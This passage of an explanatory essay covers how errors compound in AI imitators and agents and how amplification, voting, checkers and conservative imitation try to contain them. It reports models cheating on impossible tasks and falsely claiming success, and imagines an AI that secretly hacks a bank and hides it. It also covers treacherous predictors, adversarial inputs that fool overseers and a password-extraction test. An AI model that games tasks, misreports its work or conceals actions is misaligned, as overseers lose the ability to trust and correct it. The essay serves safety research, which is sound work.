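The imitator in the top row makes about ten errors per run but usually succeeds, because it gets all ten pivotal steps right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The imitator in the middle row has half the average error rate but almost always fails, because its probability of getting them all right is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The formula greatly underestimates the first imitator's chance of success, overestimates the second's, and ranks the two in the wrong order.

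If the demonstrator always takes the right action, the excess log loss is about 0.0101 nats per step in the top row and 0.0069 in the middle row, so an engineer who chose by average log loss would also pick the imitator that fails.

The imitator in the bottom row makes as many errors as the one above it but succeeds 500 times as often, because its errors are concentrated in the same runs. For example, it might misunderstand the job from the start in half of its runs. Success depends on how errors are correlated as well as on where they occur.

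*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) applies similar reasoning to text. It separates key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from tokens that follow easily from nearby words, and cites an estimate that about 9% are key. If the number of key tokens grows only with the logarithm of a text's length, reliability declines as a power of the length, much more slowly than the formula implies. If the number stops growing, reliability stops declining, so another 9,000 recoverable steps in the example above would not lower it. If the pivotal steps are a fixed share of the job, reliability again decays exponentially.

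### Adding numbers for a thousand steps

Most data on long tasks come from AI agents trained partly with reinforcement learning, so the agents aren't pure imitators. The tests also score whether the work is right rather than whether a person would have done the same. The data can still show whether errors behave as the popular formula assumes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula also gives reason for optimism, because a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps, about ten times as many.

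They then tested the formula on a task that should suit it. A model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and any mistake counted as a failure. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

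The error rate rose during the run, partly because the models' own mistakes accumulated in the text they were reading. The more artificial errors Sinha and colleagues put into the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Very large models were nearly perfect on that turn when all the earlier turns were correct, but the artificial errors still lowered their accuracy.

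In one sense these models were predicting well, since a writer who has just made ten arithmetic mistakes is likely to make another, and a predictor trained on human text should predict that. The problem arises when the model acts on the prediction and makes the next mistake itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in their context was wrong.

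Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations within a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's error rate would be about one in 10,000 per number.

Other evidence also contradicts a fixed error rate. *seqBench* (2025) reports that models are much more likely to make an error at, say, step 5 of an 80-step problem than at step 5 of a 20-step one. In many of their failures, they omit necessary actions. The formula also need not limit long jobs, since developers can split them into tiny steps and correct errors along the way, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

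### Whether agents have a half-life

The best-known data on realistic long tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that the risk of failing in the next minute's worth of human work doesn't depend on how much of the task the agent has already done. An agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success.

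A constant hazard fit the data well but not perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, which implies 80% success on 19-minute tasks, but METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it stayed above 20%.

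In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing a more flexible curve fitted to the data:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length and s sets the time scale. A constant hazard corresponds to k = 1, and a smaller k means that the hazard falls as t grows. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%. It also reduces the length of the longest task that the agent can do with 99% reliability from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

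A falling curve like this could mean that agents are most at risk early in a task, but it could also arise because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours, and the hazard is constant within each task. Average success is about 45% at one hour and 25% at four hours, whereas a single constant hazard that gives 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four. The hazard seems to fall because only the easier tasks still have a reasonable chance of success at longer lengths. Ord mentioned this explanation in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data are equally compatible with a constant hazard within each task and a rising one.

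Repeated attempts at the same task can also test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed on four attempts in a row as on one task four times as long. The task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding on all four attempts should therefore be a quarter of the length for one attempt, even if some tasks are harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the length for four attempts was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

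Zhao's estimates show no sign that the hazard falls during a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, they are evidence against a constant hazard and suggest that it rises. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models show the same pattern, but none do when Zhao keeps only the tasks with directly measured human times. The analysis also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. A rising hazard could mean either that errors compound or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

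The agreement between attempts is the strongest evidence here that failures are bunched. An agent that fails a task every time probably can't do something the task requires, rather than slipping at random. This resembles the bottom row of the table, with tasks in place of runs. But METR's scores don't show whether one hard step or general difficulty caused the failure.

### Where failed runs go wrong

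Complete records of failed runs can help locate the errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude read 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and look for the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. The median fault came only 18% of the way through the run.

That timing alone doesn't prove that errors bunch near the start, because the first fault would also typically come about 18% of the way through if faults occurred at a constant rate of just under four per run. But at that rate, about 90% of the failed runs would contain a second fault, and Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent one in only 34 of the 95. This favors early bunching, although an agent that has already made one error may have fewer chances to make an unrelated one.

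Many of the faults looked recoverable. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 29 runs an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully corrected the error. The typical response was a new plan based on the same false belief. These figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out the runs in which recovery worked. DAgger's constant u would be small for errors like these because it assumes that a competent demonstrator takes over, whereas an imitator that continues alone may fail the run because of the same error.

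Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent on track has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. If the agent never recovers, it has about an 11% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, that chance rises to about 60%. The popular formula gives 5% in both cases.

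A system's design also affects where its errors occur. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-built agent systems were heavily concentrated in the early steps, when a central agent makes the plan and assigns the work. Failures were more dispersed in a system that assembles its team of agents automatically. When a developer gives one agent the job of planning for all the others, errors in that plan do the most damage because every later step relies on it.

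## Amplification: many imitated humans working on one problem

The company that wants three years of payments audited overnight could use a tree of imitated Danas. The first copy gets the whole question, "Which of these payments were mistakes?", and splits it into ten, perhaps one for each group of suppliers. Ten more copies each split one of those into ten. After six rounds of splitting, a million copies each have a question small enough to answer directly, such as whether two invoices bill for the same delivery. Each copy above them combines the ten answers it receives into one.

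Christiano calls the ideal form of this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a more practical version, in which an algorithm can make up to n calls to a worker who has 15 minutes for each task.

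A million calls per question is expensive, so the company could distill the tree one layer at a time. The first imitator learns to predict Dana. Dana, or a copy of her, then answers questions with that imitator's help, and a second imitator learns to predict those answers. After five more rounds, one model replaces the whole tree. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* pointed out that reaching the exact ideal would take infinitely many rounds of training, so developers can only approximate it.

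The Go program AlphaGo learned in a similar way. A search found better moves than the program's network could find alone, the network learned to predict those moves, and the search then used the improved network. But the rules of Go determine who wins, which gives this loop an outside check. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that a system without such a check can judge how well it is doing only by its own opinions. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but expected that people given that much time would reach good enough answers.

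### One bad answer among a million

A tree that splits every question into ten, six times over, makes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 calls. Suppose each call fails independently with a probability of one in a million, and any failure spoils the final answer. The chance of a spoiled answer is then

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,111,111 ≈ 67%

An imitator that almost any test of single answers would pass therefore spoils two trees out of three.

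In most trees a single failure would not be fatal, because the copy that receives a bad answer might notice. Let r be the probability that a copy passes on a bad answer it receives, e the error rate and b the number of branches. The expected number of errors that reach the top is

e · Σ (b·r)^d, for d from 0 to 6

If r is 50%, about 2% of trees are spoiled. If r is 10%, about seven in a million are. The important quantity is b·r, the number of branches multiplied by the chance of missing an error. When b·r is above 1, most of the risk comes from the bottom of the tree, and deeper trees are much less reliable.

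When b·r is exactly 1, every level contributes equally to the risk, so the single call at the top contributes as much as the million calls at the bottom. Yet when log loss is averaged over all the calls, the top call gets less than a millionth of the weight. The question in the top call is also unusual, since few records show anyone dividing up a three-year audit.

Now suppose the imitator is perfect except on one rare kind of question, which it always gets wrong. Perhaps these questions involve credit notes in a format that Dana's log never contained. If they make up a millionth of all questions, the average error rate is the same as before. But any tree that meets one fails (with r back at 100%), and running it again produces the same failure. Having three copies answer every question and taking the majority's answer doesn't help either:

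| Errors, averaging one in a million calls | Trees spoiled, one copy per question | Trees spoiled, majority of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.0003% |
| Certain on one kind of question, scattered at random | 67% | 67% |
| Certain on one kind of question, 1,000 in each affected tree | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the rare questions all come from a few audits, so most trees contain none. Most customers would find the system reliable, but the few with unusual credit notes would get a wrong answer every time.

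### Three copies and a vote

In 2016 Christiano introduced the term *reliability amplification* for the problem of combining agents into a more dependable group. If a decision relies on ten agents that each fail 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils it, the decision goes wrong almost 10% of the time. If each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, a system that starts with a failure rate of one in a billion is almost certain to fail after nine rounds.

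Imitation needs a remedy for an overseer's rare errors more than some other methods do. A system that faithfully imitates an overseer who goes wrong 1% of the time also goes wrong 1% of the time. If the overseer rewards the system instead, those errors change the average reward by only about 0.01, so the system should still avoid very bad actions.

Christiano models the failure by assuming that an agent is trustworthy with probability 1 − e and an adversary with probability e. The remedy starts by sampling three agents. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

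Two or more of the agents are adversaries with a probability of about 3e², which is tiny if e is small. Exactly one is an adversary with a probability of about 3e. If a is the chance that the adversary's proposal wins in that case, the group fails with a probability of about

3e·a + 3e²

If the trustworthy agents can't recognize a good proposal, a is 1/3 and the vote doesn't reduce the failure rate. If they always can, a is zero and the failure rate falls from e to about 3e², for example from one in a thousand to three in a million. Christiano considered this the best case and thought a reduction by a constant factor more likely. If a is 10%, for example, each vote cuts the failure rate to about 30% of its previous value, so two rounds, which take nine agents, cut it to about 9% of the original rate.

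Computer engineers have long used majority votes to correct faults, but Christiano named three conditions that make voting harder for agents like these.

The agents have to be able to agree. A calculation has one right answer, which every working computer will give, but an audit can be done well in many ways. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognize one another's, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. On a long audit, three copies of Dana might each have a different plan. If the group adopts one and the copy that made it later goes wrong, the other two don't know how to continue. Christiano argues that the agents must therefore develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on with.

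The participants' abilities have to be roughly balanced. Two honest people who deliberate with a malicious superintelligence will probably lose the argument. Even if the adversary can't get its own proposal adopted, it can cast the deciding vote between the other two proposals, and if it is much smarter, it can choose the one with a flaw that the people can't see.

Agents that criticize each other's proposals also have less time for their own, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable. Whether the whole scheme makes progress depends on how much each method changes capability relative to reliability. Suppose splitting questions adds three units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by ten, and each vote lowers capability by one unit. If a vote divides the failure rate by ten, the system gains two units with no loss of reliability. If a vote only halves the failure rate, restoring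 reliability takes about 3.3 votes, which loses more capability than the splitting added. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some combination of methods would produce a net gain.

One reader noticed that the argument requires the failure rate to be small on every input. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. The reader also asked what could make an agent fail completely but at random, regardless of the question. Most of the errors in the compression, driving and chess experiments were instead tied to particular inputs, and a second copy of the same model would usually have made them too.

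### Questions that fool every copy

Christiano treated these errors as a separate problem. A person might have an urge to wreck everything one day in a million, and a group of copies can outvote the one copy that has it. But if a clever argument would persuade that person to sabotage the project, it would persuade every copy that saw it, so voting wouldn't help. Christiano calls such an input an attack. He uses the term *security amplification* for the problem of making a group harder to attack than its individual members.

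The proposed solution is to split questions until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. This needs a measure of simplicity. Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to make up questions at random, and defines a question's complexity as

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with Q. Half of the time, the person does this by thinking of a larger question and picking one of its parts. A part that could belong to many larger questions is therefore more likely to come up, and so simpler. "Do these two invoices have the same delivery address?" could be part of thousands of audits. If each question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as it leaves out about five bits of information about the whole.

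Developers could test whether simple questions are safe. One person trying a question every 30 seconds during working hours would test roughly 200,000 a year, and ten people would test two million. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, but not that 10³⁰ contain none, and he wasn't sure where between those numbers attacks would appear. The two numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits. English is commonly estimated to carry roughly one bit per letter, so 27 bits is only about five words.

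Splitting a task among copies of an agent can keep each copy from reading text that would make it fail. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy holds a single word and answers questions about it, the group can work out what a sentence means without any copy reading the whole phrase. A persuasive but wrong argument is harder to handle this way, because some copy eventually has to judge whether its steps follow. Christiano later concluded that this method can't work on its own, though the basic approach still seemed plausible.

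A critic of the method pointed out that copies who each see only a fragment can still carry out any computation together. The group could therefore remain vulnerable to a hostile input even if no individual copy is. Yudkowsky raised the related problem that people who follow instructions without seeing the whole can implement something none of them understands, so their good intentions don't carry over to the result. Christiano agreed that good intentions among the members don't guarantee that the group acts well. He argued that trouble comes from particular kinds of optimization, which developers can try to exclude at every step.

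Security amplification also doesn't remove weaknesses that training introduces, and this limit matters more for imitators. Christiano intended it to remove weaknesses that come from the human, such as Dana's leniency toward a supplier with a sad story. If the imitator has dropped Dana's duplicate check, splitting the audit helps only if one of the copies above assigns the check.

### An overseer who knows only common questions

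Some skills are lost when a task is split among many copies. Christiano discusses translation, an example he credits to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal. A translator has learned a lot about French that they can't put into words and can use only when they read and translate a sentence. If no copy ever sees a whole sentence, that knowledge is lost. After enough rounds, the system may lose all knowledge of French and have to look words up in a dictionary.

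Christiano accepts this drawback. The proposal in effect replaces the original human with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. The hope is that enough copies can still solve any problem in principle by learning from outside sources, including human experts, though Christiano wasn't sure of this.

Dai argued that the loss extends to the qualities meant to make the system safe. Christiano wants copies to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. A person does this using an understanding of other people that is as hard to put into words as knowledge of French. An overseer without it would take requests too literally and miss their ambiguity. Learning about people from outside experts brings back the original difficulty, because questions large enough to convey the knowledge could also contain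 an attack on the expert. *Prize for probable problems* records that Christiano awarded the criticism $5,000 in a contest.

In the discussion, Dai imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that a reasonably competent system should avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the theft because the user would have stopped it. He thought developers could more plausibly prevent this deliberate concealment because it is an error of commission, meaning that the AI has to do something to cause it.

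But impoverishment mainly causes omissions. Dana sometimes senses that an email from a regular supplier sounds slightly wrong, and phones. That impression comes from reading the whole email and years of earlier ones, so a tree that gives each copy one line would lose it even if every copy imitated Dana perfectly. Smaller pieces protect the copies better against a fraudster's story, but they also remove more of what an experienced person would notice in the story.

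### Copies of copies

The distillation loop raises the question of how quickly small copying errors grow. Let d be the chance that a newly trained imitator gets an answer wrong that its teacher would have got right, and suppose each teacher consults ten copies of the previous imitator. If any bad answer is fatal, the error rate after n rounds can be as high as

eₙ = 10·eₙ₋₁ + d

Starting with e₀ = d, six rounds give a limit of 1,111,111·d, the same multiple as for the full tree. Distillation saves nearly all of the computation, but in the worst case it removes none of the errors. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* also warns that the best available prediction of one person doesn't generally lead to good predictions of HCH.

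Yudkowsky calls these models "DD-imitations", meaning imperfect imitations of systems made of imperfect imitations. He said he would start to take a practical interest in amplification if he believed, among other things, that they reliably preserve the goodness of the person at the start. (His earlier question, about how to measure the distance between a person and a copy, applies again at every round.)

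Yudkowsky gives two reasons for doubt. One is that training a system for some behavior produces that behavior most of the time, but with odd exceptions, which he calls "squiggles". The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers, which can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on one altered too slightly for a person to notice. He expects powerful systems to run into their own squiggles, because searching for an effective answer also means searching through unusual inputs. He doesn't think a realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

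The other is that random errors could be enough. In a discussion with Hubinger, a commenter summarized Yudkowsky's view as saying that the main risk is that the copies won't be faithful enough, even if nothing is choosing the errors maliciously, and that anyone able to make sufficiently faithful copies would already have built a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was close, and added that sufficiently complicated arrangements would break even a perfectly simulated person, though he expected schemes like HCH to fail long before that.

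Christiano's main reply was that imperfect imitators will "mess up all over the place", but the goal is to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". This requires other tools, including an overseer that understands how the imitator reaches its answers. On squiggles, Christiano compared the problem to writing a cryptography library, which takes effort to get working but then lets users raise the security setting as computers get faster, without redesigning it. Christiano put the chance that alignment is like this at more than a third, and understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't.

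Many of the errors in the earlier experiments were of the kind Christiano describes. Compressed models forgot facts and chess imitators missed tactics, and neither failure has to be explained by a hidden aim. That supports the claim that a weaker copy can keep good intentions. But a copy of Dana that means well and never phones a supplier will approve the same frauds as one that doesn't care. Christiano acknowledges that such imitators might not be competent and relies on amplification to make up for this.

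Hubinger defends the narrower claim that some fairly simple kinds of agent would imitate safely if imitation really were their goal. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a model that merely behaves like a person is unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train, since it may have some other goal that happens to produce similar behavior. Most agents whose goal is imitation would have a reason to seize more computers so as to imitate better. Hubinger's agent would lack that reason because it would care only about which action it outputs, not about the state of the world. It would also need a stable idea of where it ends and the world begins.

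Hubinger treats getting training to produce such an agent as a separate problem. He thinks neural network training is best described as favoring simple models, with a cap on running time. Such a cap would also exclude honest imitators that are slow. His proposal mainly defends against errors that a model makes on purpose, and an agent that sincerely tries to imitate Dana could still miss duplicates.

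### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant tested splitting and voting on a very long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose a single move and was given only the current position, the last move and a fixed strategy.

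For each move, the software kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and no voting, a perfect run is practically impossible. With k = 3, the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99.9%. The required k grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

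The method's success depended largely on errors being independent. In a trial of 10,000 random positions, no position produced an error in both of two runs. In the full task, if errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. With lenient settings, this happened on many more. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since the error rate rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

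One move, step 10,241, needed 18 votes. The software lists the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and both sample wrong answers that the researchers published came from taking the first disk in a list to be the top one. Both gave the same illegal move, but with the resulting position written differently, so the software counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for that move. Extra samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common. Nobody found out why this position was so much harder than the others.

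One slightly harder position, where the model was right only 40% of the time, would probably have ruined the run. With k = 3, the right answer would win that vote 23% of the time. Requiring a bigger lead would lower its chances further, to less than 2% at k = 10. Yet this move would raise the average error rate by less than one in a million. A system can therefore correct a million ordinary errors by voting and still fail because its errors are concentrated on a single move.

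The puzzle is also an easy case for splitting, because the question included the strategy and every move has one right answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes such systems with the mathematics of error-correcting codes and finds that the million-step design fits the theory's basic principle of checking each small piece separately. But the theory doesn't cover general debate between models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a system that splits its own questions, using multiplication problems. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. They consider it an open question whether important real problems can be split this finely.

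### Checkers and the errors they miss

When a question has many good answers, one model can write an answer and others can decide whether to accept it. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tried this on a mathematics problem that GPT-4o-mini normally solved. When a scripted user insisted on a particular wrong answer, the model answered wrongly 62 times out of 100. Six copies of the model then checked each answer, and if fewer than four approved, the software requested a new one. Of the accepted answers, 15.6% were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer.

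The checkers were copies of the model that had just given in to an insistent user. They saw only the problem and the final answer, so they were not exposed to the pressure that caused the error. This is a small example of what security amplification is supposed to do.

In a second test, the checkers did see the attack. A customer service bot had a secret password, and one prompt got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 attempts (22%). With checking, 3.2% of accepted replies revealed it. Both experiments used old models and one prompt each, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how well it works in general.

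Watts and Sokol also show that checking changes which errors remain, because more convincing bad answers are more likely to pass. They first assumed that checkers were equally likely to catch any bad answer, and estimated that the mathematics task could reach a failure rate of one in a trillion at 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. When they instead measured how often checkers approved each sampled answer, the estimate rose to 109 times.

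An invented example illustrates how strong this selection can be. Suppose 99% of bad answers are clumsy, and each checker approves them 20% of the time. The other 1% are persuasive, and each checker approves them 90% of the time. If at least four of six checkers must approve an answer, they reject most of the bad ones, but 37% of those that get through are the persuasive kind, which the checkers are worst at catching. If a bad answer is more convincing than every good one, adding checkers makes the result worse, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can completely rule this out.

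### Automated researchers

AI developers are starting to use large groups of models for research, including research on making the next models safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the models is trying to sabotage it.

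Their reasoning about individual errors resembles the arithmetic of checkers. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a model that writes a test for deceptive behavior might name the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested could see the test's purpose.

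The claim about approval applies less to pure imitators. A model that only predicts what human researchers write would make many human mistakes, including some that reviewers know how to find. But developers normally train research agents with rewards as well. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from spring 2026 that used impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures show that serious errors are common on hard tasks, but not that the errors are concentrated where reviewers would miss them. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many of the current errors fairly easily. They argue for their prediction about harder work but did not test it.

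The other half of their case, that errors are correlated, applies fully to imitators, because copies of one model share weights and training data. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 5%. An assessment that treated the errors as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of about 500,000, even though each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

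Splitting the work doesn't solve this. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing schemes for supervising AI by breaking up tasks, including amplification, assume that a person can judge each piece correctly and that the pieces are easy to recombine. In a safety assessment, the pieces are probabilities that depend on one another in unknown ways. Relying on a few key papers would make them easier to combine, but the result would then depend on the judgment of whoever chose the papers. The tree of Danas has the same difficulty at every level. A copy that receives ten reports of clean accounts can't tell from the reports whether the accounts are clean or all ten copies have overlooked the same kind of fraud.

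## Ways to find and reduce errors on rare, important steps

An error on a rare, important step is often easy to fix once someone notices it. But a company that runs a million copies of Dana can show the real Dana only a few of their answers, so it matters a great deal which answers she sees.

### One check a day

In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano turned this into a mathematical problem. Every day, a system answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer just one. If any of the 100,000 predictions is bad, the day goes badly. Christiano assumes that the predictor's total log loss over any series of examples is at most 10 bits higher than that of a satisfactory predictor, and that a day goes well if the predictor's expected loss that day is less than 1 bit higher than the satisfactory predictor's.

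Suppose the person answers one of the day's 100,000 questions, chosen at random. The extra loss on a bad day is at least 1 bit, but it may all come from one question, so the average loss found per check may be only 1/100,000 of a bit. Using up the 10 bits can therefore take a million bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano doubted that any method could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. In the worst case, many models are equally plausible, each makes one peculiar prediction of its own, and each check exposes only one model. Standard methods can limit the bad days to 1,000 if the learner keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least a thousandth of them are about as good as the satisfactory predictor. The person answers whichever question the hypotheses' predictions differ on most. A neural network has no such list, and Christiano didn't know how to find the right question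 without one.

Amplification makes the problem harder. In Christiano's example, a person wants to know how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits, and splits the question by asking about each possible next digit. There are about 10³⁰ possible questions, most of which the system never answers. But if the system would answer one of them badly, and can predict this, the error spreads to the question above and eventually to the total. Christiano wrote that if this version of the problem has no solution, it is a real challenge to the whole scheme.

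Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a related approach called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". For example, the learner might start with 100 experts, at least one of them good. If all the experts with a good record so far give nearly the same prediction, the learner uses it. Otherwise it asks the human and scores the experts on the answer. But it is hard to prove that this works for anything more complicated than a short list of experts or a class of simple linear formulas.

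Asking about disagreements can be risky if the learner may invent its own questions. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* points out that a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that does harm when a human reads it. The paper proposes asking only about questions that come up naturally, so that a malicious predictor can still wait for a particular question but can't write one. Disagreements may also arise when nobody has time to answer, so the paper suggests looking for them in advance among questions that are likely to come up, using a search too weak to find carefully designed questions.

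### An imitator that refuses to guess

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues developed this idea into an imitator with proven guarantees. It works in an environment that never resets, so a mistake can have permanent effects. For each decision, it does the following:

1. It gives every hypothesis about the demonstrator a weight, based on its prior weight and on how well it predicted the demonstrator's own choices so far.
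2. It keeps the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more likely ones, where α is a small number that the developer sets.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%. With the leftover probability, the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

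Suppose a supplier asks to change its bank details, and three leading hypotheses disagree about what Dana will do:

| | Approve | Email | Phone | Refuse | Ask Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 5% | 10% | 80% | 5% | |
| Hypothesis B | 10% | 10% | 75% | 5% | |
| Hypothesis C | 90% | 6% | 2% | 2% | |
| Imitator | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 85% |

If the three gave an ordinary invoice a 93%, 94% and 95% chance of payment, with similarly small differences elsewhere, the imitator would ask only about 2% of the time.

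As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than Dana would. If it asks her with probability θ, the total probability of any action, including the times when she chooses, is at most 1 + θ times its probability if Dana always chose. An action she would never take therefore has probability zero. If a treacherous model had 10% of the weight, an ordinary imitator that averaged its hypotheses could pay a thief 10% of the time, but this one would ask Dana instead.

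An imitator can use the demonstrator's caution as evidence of what is important, without estimating the stakes itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that people already keep truly devastating events very unlikely, and that if a demonstrator never does something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason. An increase in an action's probability from one in a billion to 1% should therefore cause much more concern than an increase from 1% to 2%. This approach works only for things the demonstrator is careful to avoid.

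Having the imitator ask the demonstrator when its hypotheses disagree doesn't protect rare precautions. Suppose Dana, the demonstrator, visits a supplier's premises on one request in 10,000, apparently at random, and one of the imitator's leading hypotheses is that she never does. The imitator then gives visits a probability of zero and asks her on about one request in 10,000. When it asks, she decides to visit one time in 10,000, so visits now happen once in 100 million requests. At 10,000 requests a year, Dana would make about one visit a year on her own, but only one every 10,000 years with the imitator in charge. Since the imitator learns only from the choices Dana makes when it asks, it also takes about that long to discover the mistake. If something visible in the request prompts her visits, however, the hypotheses will disagree sharply when it appears, and the imitator will ask. Cohen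 and colleagues acknowledge that some events may happen only with the demonstrator in charge, though none happen only with the imitator in charge.

The same design could restrain a model during reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues compare penalties for straying from two kinds of imitator. With an ordinary imitator, the penalty roughly enforces the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". With the conservative one, the rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". They call the conservative imitator intractable, so for now the result applies only to an idealized system.

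### What the theorems promise

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, |A| the number of available actions and θₜ the chance that the imitator asks at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average,

Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so the imitator must ask less and less often, but it may never stop. For example, if it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the sum would be finite, but it would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

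The probability that the true hypothesis always stays among the leading ones is at least 1 − α/w. This is because the odds against it start at about 1/w to 1, and answers from the real demonstrator can't raise those odds on average. The chance that the odds ever reach 1/α to 1 is therefore at most about α/w.

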